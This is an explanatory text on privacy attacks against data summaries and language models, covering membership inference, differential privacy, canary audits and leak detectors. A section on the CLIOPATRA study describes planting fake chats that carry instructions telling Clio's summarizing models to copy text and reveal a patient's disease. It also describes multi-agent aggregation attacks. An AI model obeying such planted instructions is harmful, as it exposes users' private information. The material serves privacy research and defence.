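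A guarantee of getting 80 of 100 people right is impressive if half of them have the secret. It is worthless if only five do, because answering "no" for everybody would get 95 right.

The attack also needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which no system could answer. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of people. It uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of constraints, but it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100, or 1%.

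An attacker can pick people out without naming them by asking about attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Some members of Cohen's team used such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which motivated it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

Averages can also reveal whether someone is in a database. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) could tell whether a person's DNA was in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. Genetic studies used to publish the share of participants' DNA that carried each variant, which is much the same information as such a mixture provides. Anyone who has a person's genetic data can check whether it is closer to the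 study's averages or to those of a reference group. One participant in a thousand hardly changes any single average, but the differences add up over many thousands of variants. If the study recruited patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. According to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to such data after Homer's team published. Researchers now run comparable membership tests on trained language models.

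### Harmless answers from several agents

An attacker can also combine answers written as ordinary sentences. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which several AI agents each hold one table of an organization's data. In one example, the first agent's table matches customer numbers to names, the second's lists each customer's purchases, and the third's lists insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is worried about his heart. No agent's table contains that conclusion, so no agent could have quoted or paraphrased it. A tripwire listing "blood pressure monitor" would go off even when the second agent mentioned the product in answering a legitimate question.

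The attacker was the model Qwen3-32B. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so its success rates are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker would achieve unaided. They also tested harmless combinations of answers to see whether a defense interfered with legitimate work. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks that failed, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

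| What the defending agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step about each question | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimated what the questioner already knew | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Voted several times each and refused if any vote was to refuse | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
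| Pooled their histories and refused if any agent objected | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the first row, 31.1% of attacks on Qwen and 31.1% of its harmless tasks failed. For Gemini, both rates were 34.1%. These agents were apparently no more careful with dangerous combinations than with harmless ones, and many of the failed attacks may have been ordinary mistakes.

Pooling histories looks like the best of these defenses. It stopped 86% to 90% of attacks, and all three models completed slightly more harmless tasks than with step-by-step reasoning alone. Patil and colleagues report a slightly higher combined score for repeated voting on Qwen, 78.7 against 78.4. But that score is supposed to be the average of the two percentages, and 97.1 and 57.4 average about 77, not 78.7.

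In the best case, Gemini with pooled histories, the agents both stopped the attack and completed the matching harmless task in only 61.8% of pairs. Pooling histories also creates a risk, because it collects in one place the fragments an attacker would otherwise have to gather. In every row but the first, the agents had a list of combinations to protect, and a company can't list a combination it doesn't foresee.

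### How Clio summarizes private conversations

AI companies want to know what people use chatbots for, and publishing group summaries seems much safer than letting researchers read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose.

Clio first has a model write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A second model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Finally, an auditing model rates each description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

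Anthropic tested the system on 5,000 conversations. The auditing model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The last result may rest on only about 50 clusters, if the test matched the 100 conversations per cluster that Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. That is too few to rule out a true failure rate of almost 6%.

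The auditing model had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples. The team created the private examples in that test by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into clean descriptions, so the score mainly shows that the model recognizes such details.

Outsiders have since examined the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only cluster descriptions and totals, which Anthropic then published. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from that data and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular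 open-source project, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that project.

The appendix also gives a small example of differencing. Clio hides any category with too few users, but if it reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have been high. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

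### Filling a cluster with fake conversations

The Imperial team worked only from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who can also plant conversations. They added an invented patient's chat about symptoms and a disease to 1,000 public chats, then ran their own copy of Clio on the full set. They repeated this for 100 patients.

The attacker knows the patient's age, sex and one symptom. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats with those same details. If the patient's chat lands in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it, even though only one of the 50 chats is real. Otherwise the cluster stays at 49 and Clio drops it. The planted chats also contain instructions for Clio's models, telling the first to copy the text unchanged and the second to state the patient's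 disease.

When Claude models ran the system, an attacker who used another model to read the descriptions named the right disease for 39 of the 100 patients, compared with 22 for a model guessing from age, sex and symptom alone. When Qwen models ran the system, the attacker got 81 right. A more cautious attacker used exact matching to search the descriptions for disease names and the details it already knew, and answered only when both appeared. On the Claude version, it answered for 17 patients and was right every time.

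Large datasets made the attack much harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed on the Claude version fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

The auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease, and rated more than half of them 5 out of 5. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that age and sex are common details. Both points are true, but someone who already knows a patient's age, sex and symptoms can learn the disease from the description.

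An owner who searched for disease names would have flagged many harmless medical clusters. String searches would have been much more useful in another of the team's tests, where each target had pasted a random 24-character access key into a chat and the attack recovered 56 of 100 keys. Anthropic has the original conversations, so its software could check each description for long random strings copied from them.

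Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterwards, samples at random from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review every description. If it sampled one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to submit about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's own chat would be included only 1% of the time. Planting chats would therefore be a poor way to attack one chosen person. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already submit conversations in bulk.

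Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster. An attacker would then need more accounts, but one with enough of them could still fill the cluster. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to this kind of active attack. He adds that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. Since the August 2026 release, that reason no longer applies to all of the data.

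### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a system publishes, whatever the attacker already knows and however many records the attacker has planted. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomized system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible outputs,

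Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

When δ is zero, adding or removing Joan Petrie's record can make any output at most e^ε times more or less likely, so a small ε means strong protection. δ is a small extra allowance, such as 0.00001, that many practical methods need.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that Petrie's record is in a dataset of kidney patients, which is odds of 1 to 9. If δ is zero, the published output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

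| ε | e^ε | Highest probability the outsider could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise on a count has an average size of about 1/ε. But one person can change a salary total by a whole salary, so the total needs more noise. If the company in the opening example caps salaries at £150,000 in the calculation and sets ε to 1, it adds noise averaging £150,000 to each total. Subtracting one noisy total from the other gives the leaver's salary with an average error of £225,000, too large for the estimate to be useful to a snooper. The noise also changes the average for the twelve people by about £12,500. In a company of 12,000, the same noise would change the average by only £12.50.

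The ε values of separate releases add up, so publishing both totals gives a combined ε of 2. Differential privacy prevents reconstruction by limiting this sum. If a system must answer 1,000 counting questions with a combined ε of 1, the simplest accounting leaves 0.001 for each, and every count gets noise of about 1,000.

The set E in the definition can be all the outputs from which a reader would draw a particular conclusion, not just those that contain a listed string. The limit therefore applies whether the reader gets there by subtraction, by linear programming or by using a language model to find hints. Later processing of the output can't weaken the limit unless it goes back to the original records.

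### How much accuracy it costs

Urania is Google's differentially private alternative to Clio. It clusters conversations with a noisy algorithm and adds noise to the cluster sizes. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes each cluster's description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so it has no private text to copy.

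Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. Each total in this table is the sum of the ε values of Urania's separate steps.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at the last setting, which Liu and colleagues label "high privacy", the formal guarantee would allow the outsider's suspicion about Petrie to rise from 10% to 94%. The descriptions also became vaguer. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation in a cluster about Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

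A model acting as a judge chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored the two systems separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are good.

Real attacks may fall far short of the formal limit. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε at 25, which makes e^ε about 72 billion and the guarantee practically meaningless. The cautious attacker's answers were still right only 15% to 51% of the time, down from 100% against Clio, because the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. At an ε of 50, its answers were right 58% to 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran a simpler attack, which scored an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. With 200 runs, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

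Google has since applied Urania to conversations in which users asked its Nano Banana model to generate or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares five other formally private systems.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, but many people have more than one. If someone discusses an illness in ten conversations, removing them all means applying the definition ten times, so the limit for that person is ten times ε.

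### Facts that many records share

The same arithmetic explains why differential privacy doesn't hide a fact that many records contain. Suppose 200 employees ask a chatbot about their company's secret plan to buy a rival, and the provider publishes a count of such conversations with ε at 0.1. The noise shifts the count by about 10 on average, so the published figure will probably be near 200. Differential privacy guarantees only that removing any one conversation would make almost no difference to the result, so the count still reveals the plan.

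An aggregate can also expose someone whose record was never in the data. If a noisy but accurate report shows that payroll staff across the company received a 4% raise, readers can guess that Petrie, who works in payroll, did too. They could make the same guess if the company had left her record out of the data.

Under Anthropic's privacy rules, revealing a company's unannounced plans is a harm. Clio's minimum number of accounts protects such plans when only a few people discuss them, but not when 200 do. A watch list that includes the plan's code name is still useful in that case, because noise won't reliably remove a name that appears in hundreds of conversations. Some of Urania's methods for building its keyword list are also designed to favor words that many conversations share.

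## What can membership inference detect that string search cannot?

Homer's team could tell that a person's DNA was in a mixture without separating it from everyone else's. Membership inference similarly tests whether a given record was in a model's training data by measuring how the model responds to that record, so it can work even if the model never writes out any of the record.

Auditors often run these tests on canaries. They put a random half of a batch into the training data, keep the other half out, and count how often a test correctly identifies which half a canary came from.

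### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure. Suppose the canary is a sentence that ends in a random six-digit number. The auditor calculates the probability that the trained model assigns to the sentence with each of the million possible numbers, sorts the results from most to least probable, and looks up the rank of the number that was really in the training data. Then

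exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

With a million candidates, rank 1 gives about 20 bits, rank 1,000 gives about 10, and rank 500,000 gives 1. If the canary had no effect on the model, every rank would be equally likely, so the canary would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 10 bits or more.

Exposure can be high even when a search of the model's outputs would find nothing. The marker in Joan Petrie's record, TW-8c41e07b5d92, is one of 280 trillion possible markers. Suppose that after training, the model has a one in a billion chance of completing "TW-" with the right twelve digits. Someone would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of seeing the marker. But the marker is now about 280,000 times as probable as the average candidate, so it should rank at or near the top. An auditor can't score all 280 trillion candidates but can compare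 the marker with a random million of them.

### Comparing models trained with and without the record

Exposure works for random digits because all the candidates are equally likely before training, but some ordinary sentences are more likely than others. A model may assign a high probability to "Joan has reduced her hours" because it is plain English. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same text. They train reference models in the same way as the target (the model under test) but on data they control. If the target gives the sentence a probability of one in a million and the reference models average one in eight million, the ratio is 8, which suggests that the target trained on it.

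The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, is a more thorough version. The tester trains dozens or hundreds of reference models, each on a random half of the data, so each record is in the training data of about half the models. The tester then calculates each model's loss on the record, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The losses form one bell curve for models that trained on the record and another for models that didn't. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's loss, divided by the height of the second curve at the same point.

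Suppose the losses average 2.0 when the model is trained with the record and 2.4 when it is trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the target's loss is 2.1. That loss is about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. If half of all candidate records were in the training data, the probability that this record was included rises from 50% to 73%. If only one in 100 was, the probability rises from 1% to 2.7%.

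### What a high AUC can hide

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on movie reviews and, separately, on news items. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each test and added about half of them to the training data 12 times each. To score a canary, they divided the target model's probability for it by the average probability from four reference models.

When the canaries were ordinary movie reviews, the test had a high AUC of 0.911. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the canaries absent from the training data, it found only 14.8% of those that were present.

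If only one in 100 of the reviews tested had been in the training data, about 13% of the flags would be right. The AUC is high because it also counts looser thresholds, where the test flags most of the records that were in the training data but also many that weren't. Someone who wants to accuse a company of training on their work can't use those thresholds. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate (recall) at a false positive rate of 1% or lower.

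### Canaries in synthetic text

Meeus and colleagues were mainly interested in a harder case, where an outsider has synthetic text written by a model but can't query the model itself. For example, a hospital that can't share its patient records may fine-tune a model on them and share only the artificial records the model writes.

In the team's best attack in this setting, the attacker counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to calculate a probability for the canary. The attacker then divides this probability by the average calculated the same way from the reference models' synthetic text. If the canary was in the private data, its word pairs should be slightly more common in the synthetic text than they would otherwise be. Comparing the canary with the most similar synthetic texts worked less well.

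The team tested ordinary canaries taken from the same source as the training data, and unusual ones that a model had generated with a perplexity of about 250. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is. At 250, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 250 equally likely tokens. The recall figures in this table are for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Canaries | AUC with the model | Recall with the model | AUC from synthetic text | Recall from synthetic text |
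|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movie reviews | 0.911 | 14.8% | 0.741 | 10.4% |
| Unusual text among movie reviews | 0.999 | 97.2% | 0.620 | 4.2% |
| Ordinary news items | 0.993 | 94.1% | 0.676 | 5.0% |
| Unusual text among news items | 0.996 | 95.5% | 0.654 | 4.9% |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.71 and 0.66 as the main AUCs for synthetic text, a little below the best values in its own table.)

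Unusual canaries were easier to detect than ordinary ones when the attacker could query the model, but harder to detect from the synthetic text. Training on an unusual canary greatly changes the probability the model assigns to it. But the prompt for the synthetic reviews specified only a sentence with a positive or negative sentiment, and a model that follows it will rarely start a sentence the way an unusual canary does. As canaries approached random tokens, the attack on the synthetic text performed close to random guessing.

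Petrie's marker has the same weakness. A random string is good for catching a copied record and measuring exposure, but it may leave almost no trace in synthetic personnel files, even if her record influenced them. An auditor who found no sign of the marker there would learn very little about the rest of her record.

Meeus and colleagues designed a canary for this purpose that begins with words from a real review or news item and continues with less predictable generated text. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start writing something similar, and the odd continuation is easier to memorize. With 16 copies of each canary, the best mixture scored an AUC of 0.760 on the reviews, compared with 0.741 for wholly real text and 0.673 for wholly generated text. On the news items, the best mixture scored 0.716, compared with 0.676 for real text and 0.692 for generated text.

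The new design did not improve recall at a 1% false positive rate. On the reviews, the best mixture found 6.9% of the canaries, while entirely real text found 10.1%. On the news items, the best mixture again found 6.9%, while entirely generated text found 8.9%. With about 500 absent canaries, the 1% threshold depends on about five of them, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, an auditor who can't tolerate false positives has no clear reason to prefer the mixture.

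The team also checked how much of the canaries' wording reached the synthetic text. A 50-word canary contains 43 runs of eight words. On average, only 0.1 of those runs appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the canary was in the training data. An average of 29.6 of its 49 word pairs appeared when it was in the training data, and 28.0 when it wasn't. A search for eight-word runs would therefore have found almost nothing, and a matching word pair doesn't by itself show that the canary was in the training data. The membership test adds up many small differences like these.

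Canaries were much harder to detect from the synthetic text than from the model itself. A canary needed 16 copies to be about as detectable from the synthetic text as a canary with one or two copies was when the attacker could query the model. The attacker also knew how the team had trained the model and knew all the private data except which canaries were in it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital auditing its own release, but few outsiders know that much.

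### Training a second model on the synthetic text

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced the word-pair counts with a second language model. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, with 3,000 different canaries mixed in, and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails alone. They measured how much this training raised the second model's probability for each canary, and compared the results with those for 3,000 similar canaries they had never used.

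A canary may slightly shift the words and topics of many synthetic emails without appearing in any of them. Training a model on the whole set combines these shifts in its weights. This method needs no reference models, so an auditor can test the exact dataset that a company plans to release.

Most of the canaries were emails generated by Gemma at various temperatures, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear. At 0.8, the result is a believable email about a late propane delivery. At 2, the email starts normally and then breaks down into fragments of several languages. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would give 1% recall.

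| Canaries | 10 copies, word pairs | 10 copies, second model | 3 copies, word pairs | 3 copies, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | – | – |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | – | – |

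With ten copies of each canary, the second model did far better than the word-pair test, but with three it was barely better than guessing. This limits what the audit can show about an email that occurs only once. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the word-pair test, because Mitchell and colleagues ran it without the reference models that Meeus and colleagues used.

Some of the signal may be less diffuse than the explanation suggests. Each canary appeared ten times in the training data, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails, and the team used the same prompt for training and generation. If canary-like texts were equally common in the output, it would contain about 6,400 of them, or two for every canary. The paper reports no string search of the synthetic emails, so it is unclear how many of the detected canaries a search would also have found.

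The paper's pseudocode lists the canaries among the second model's training inputs, which would ruin the test by training that model on them directly. This is probably a mistake, because the text describes training only on synthetic emails, and the low scores with three copies would be hard to explain if the canaries had been included.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a connection with subliminal learning. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced this name for the transfer of traits through unrelated data. In the paper's main experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as favouring owls in its answers, wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. A string search for "owl" would find nothing in the numbers, and neither would a person reading them for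 meaning.

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. Mitchell's team used the same version of Gemma for both stages, so an auditor who doesn't know which model wrote a synthetic dataset may detect less. But subliminal learning concerns general traits, and nobody has shown that it explains how single emails leave traces in synthetic text.

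### Why the choice of canary changes the result

A developer can make a model look safer than it is by testing it with canaries that are hard to memorize. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suspect that this often happens by accident. Developers commonly plant random tokens as canaries and report little memorization, while other researchers keep extracting real training text from large models. The extracted texts are the ones the models memorized best, and random canaries may be much harder to memorize.

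The team built each canary by adding a single secret token to the end of an ordinary passage. They compared five ways of choosing that token and flagged a canary as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it was low enough. They used no reference models, and each model trained on each canary only about once.

The test found 4.2% of the canaries with random secret tokens in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a 1% false positive rate. It found 49.6% when the secrets were new tokens the developer had added to the vocabulary for the audit. A model stores a separate list of numbers for each token and mostly updates it when that token occurs in training. One example can therefore noticeably change a new token's numbers, while a common token's numbers already reflect thousands of uses.

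Random tokens sometimes worked better than new ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the test found 44.2% of the canaries with random tokens and 28.2% of those with new tokens. A higher learning rate, which makes the model change more with each training step, raised the result for new tokens to 54.6%. The 49.6% for Qwen came from training the model to predict only the secret token. Training it to predict the whole passage, as in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), reduced recall to 13.2% for new tokens and 0.8% for random ones.

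These figures describe something close to a worst case, because no real customer record contains a token that a developer invented for an audit. Auditors want a worst case when they check whether training software keeps a differential privacy promise, but it is less helpful for estimating how strongly a model memorized Petrie's record. Panda and colleagues also tested "bigram" canaries, which combine existing tokens that rarely follow one another and are closer to text that a person might write. They found 19.2% of these canaries on Qwen.

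### Near copies that add up

Developers often delete duplicates from training data because models memorize repeated text more strongly. Many look for exact duplicates, such as runs of 50 identical tokens. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested whether copies with small changes also strengthen memorization.

Researchers generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens each. For each sequence, they inserted the original and nine copies with some tokens replaced into one of 100 books. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and used a membership test to measure how well it had memorized the originals.

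| What the book contained | AUC for the original sequence |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

So nine copies with four changes each had nearly the same effect as nine exact copies. Four well-spaced changes can also get a copy past a program that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens. Such near copies are common in the Pile, the public training collection on which Ippolito's team tested MemFree. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of its duplicated sequences had at least one near copy with no more than four replacements.

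Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which announced the journal version of this work, reports that copies with 10% of their content changed keep 60% to 80% of an exact copy's effect on memorization. A company's exact-match cleaning program can leave many such copies of Petrie's record in the training data if each has a different date or email signature.

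The journal article, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, reports that memorization depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. A paraphrase in completely new sentences should therefore add little to a model's memory of the original text, although the announcement's description of the copies as "reworded" could give the opposite impression. A training-data mark that has to survive paraphrase needs a different design.

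### Weak results on pretraining data

The experiments above mostly used fine-tuning on small datasets, often with many copies of each canary. Membership inference works much less well for ordinary pretraining documents, which a model typically trains on only once, among a vast number of others. According to Panda and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested several methods that need no reference models and found them largely ineffective.

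Earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on pretrained models, but many of them compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. Such a test can succeed without detecting any memorization. If the older articles discuss the 2022 World Cup and the newer ones discuss the 2024 Olympics, anyone can sort them by topic without using the model. When researchers draw both groups at random from the same collection, the same methods often do little better than guessing. Canaries avoid this problem if the auditor decides at random which ones to include in the training data.

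That left open whether the weak results came from weak tests. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models in each main attack.

LiRA did better than guessing, but with one pass through a dataset of the recommended size, its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. More passes made detection easier. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Documents that came late in training were also easier to detect than early ones.

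These results suggest an upper limit for weaker methods on models of this kind. They can't be applied directly to the largest commercial models, which have far more parameters and may have trained on some documents many times. Hardly anyone could afford to train 128 reference copies of such a model.

An average can also hide unstable decisions about single documents. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order may change LiRA's decision about a document. The published version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that many of these decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

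*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar weakness when developers use standard methods to limit overfitting. LiRA's precision fell sharply from near perfect once the researchers also assumed that few candidates were members and set the threshold without knowing which ones were. Its ranking of records by risk remained useful, so a company could use LiRA to choose which records to examine first, but it shouldn't treat each flag as proof of membership.

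### Detecting a record without being able to read it

A convincing positive result shows that a record influenced the model, but not that anyone can extract the record's contents. Hayes and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 documents that LiRA had scored as most likely to be members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members. The team then calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens of each document when given the first 50. Even the easiest member to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or about a one in 100,000 chance per attempt.

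A membership test also requires already having the record, or a good guess at it. Someone who knows nothing about Petrie's illness can't learn of it by testing whether a model trained on her file, unless the training data came only from kidney patients. In that case, a positive result would reveal her illness, as it could for the participants in Homer's genetic studies.

With ordinary documents, near copies make it harder to tell which record influenced the model. A high score for Petrie's record might come from an earlier draft or from an email that quoted most of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes a related problem with defining membership by shared runs of text. A model may complete a passage word for word even when that definition classes the passage as absent from the training data. A long random canary is so unlikely to have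 an accidental near copy that a high score almost certainly comes from the canary itself.

An auditor has to run a separate extraction test to find out whether a model will also disclose a record. Mitchell and colleagues gave their models the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked the next ten. Even the second model, trained only on synthetic emails, completed more of the canaries from the original training data than of the unused ones, so at least some of the canaries' wording had passed through the synthetic emails. The most believable canaries, generated at temperature 0.8, were the easiest to complete, although stranger ones were easier to detect with the membership test.

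## Do detectors that compare meaning close the gap?

Neither string search caught the paraphrase of Joan Petrie's record: "Petrie in Leeds payroll makes a bit over sixty-one thousand. She's part-time because her kidneys have stopped working." A detector that compares meaning has a better chance of catching it. The three main kinds use embedding similarity, entailment models and LLM judges. The best find most reworded leaks in published tests, but they also flag harmless messages, so when leaks are rare, most of their alarms are false.

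### Embedding similarity

Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. The company embeds Petrie's record once and then embeds each message the assistant sends. A program compares the two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their vector lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. The program raises an alarm when a message scores above a threshold, such as 0.8.

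The similarity score depends heavily on wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a "drift guard", a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. A better threshold would hardly have helped. Even with one tuned on the test data, the average of its success rates on altered and faithful rewrites stayed below 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

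A leak detector has the opposite job but the same weakness. Suppose a training manual contains a sample record: "Joan Smith, payroll officer, Leeds. Salary £41,400. Reduced hours since March because of childcare." This record shares most of its words with Petrie's and may well score higher than the paraphrase, which shares very few. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag the manual. Frias compared reversed instructions that kept most of the original wording with faithful ones that replaced it. In all 180 comparisons, the reversed instruction was closer to the original.

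Changed numbers are a particular problem. The drift guard did worse on altered quantities, and on "must" weakened to "should", than on negation. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models rated the right answer as closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and exactly 50% of the time for four-digit numbers. This test probably overstates the problem for a leak detector, which only has to notice that two salaries differ, not that 20 is more than 15.

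Negating a sentence can leave its similarity score almost unchanged. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) illustrates this well-known fault with a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Adding the words "very well" left a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating the sentence left 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple negation test. An embedding detector may therefore treat "Joan doesn't have kidney failure" as a disclosure of her illness. Strictly speaking, that is a false alarm, although the denial might still make a colleague wonder whether she is ill.

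Long messages cause misses instead. If a ten-page staffing report mentions Petrie's kidneys in one clause, its embedding will mostly reflect the rest of the report. The program can split the report into short passages and keep the highest score, but every passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless passage has a 0.1% chance of triggering one, a report of 100 harmless passages has an almost 10% chance.

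Some embedding models do much better than the one in the drift guard. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest of nine configurations separated them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But the best thresholds for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording typically differed by 0.26, and the similarity score doesn't show which kind of pair is being compared. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type, so the individual figures are rough.

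### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The company writes each secret as a short statement, such as "Joan Petrie has kidney failure". A program splits every message into passages, pairs each passage with each statement, and raises an alarm if any passage probably implies a statement.

Testing whether a passage implies the secret statement should catch the paraphrase, since kidneys that have stopped working imply kidney failure. It should not flag "Joan doesn't have kidney failure", which contradicts the statement. Long reports are also less of a problem, because the program tests each passage separately. But the passages can't be too short. "She's part-time because her kidneys have stopped working" doesn't identify Petrie without the sentence before it. If the name is in the first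 paragraph and the illness in the fifth, no short passage implies the statement.

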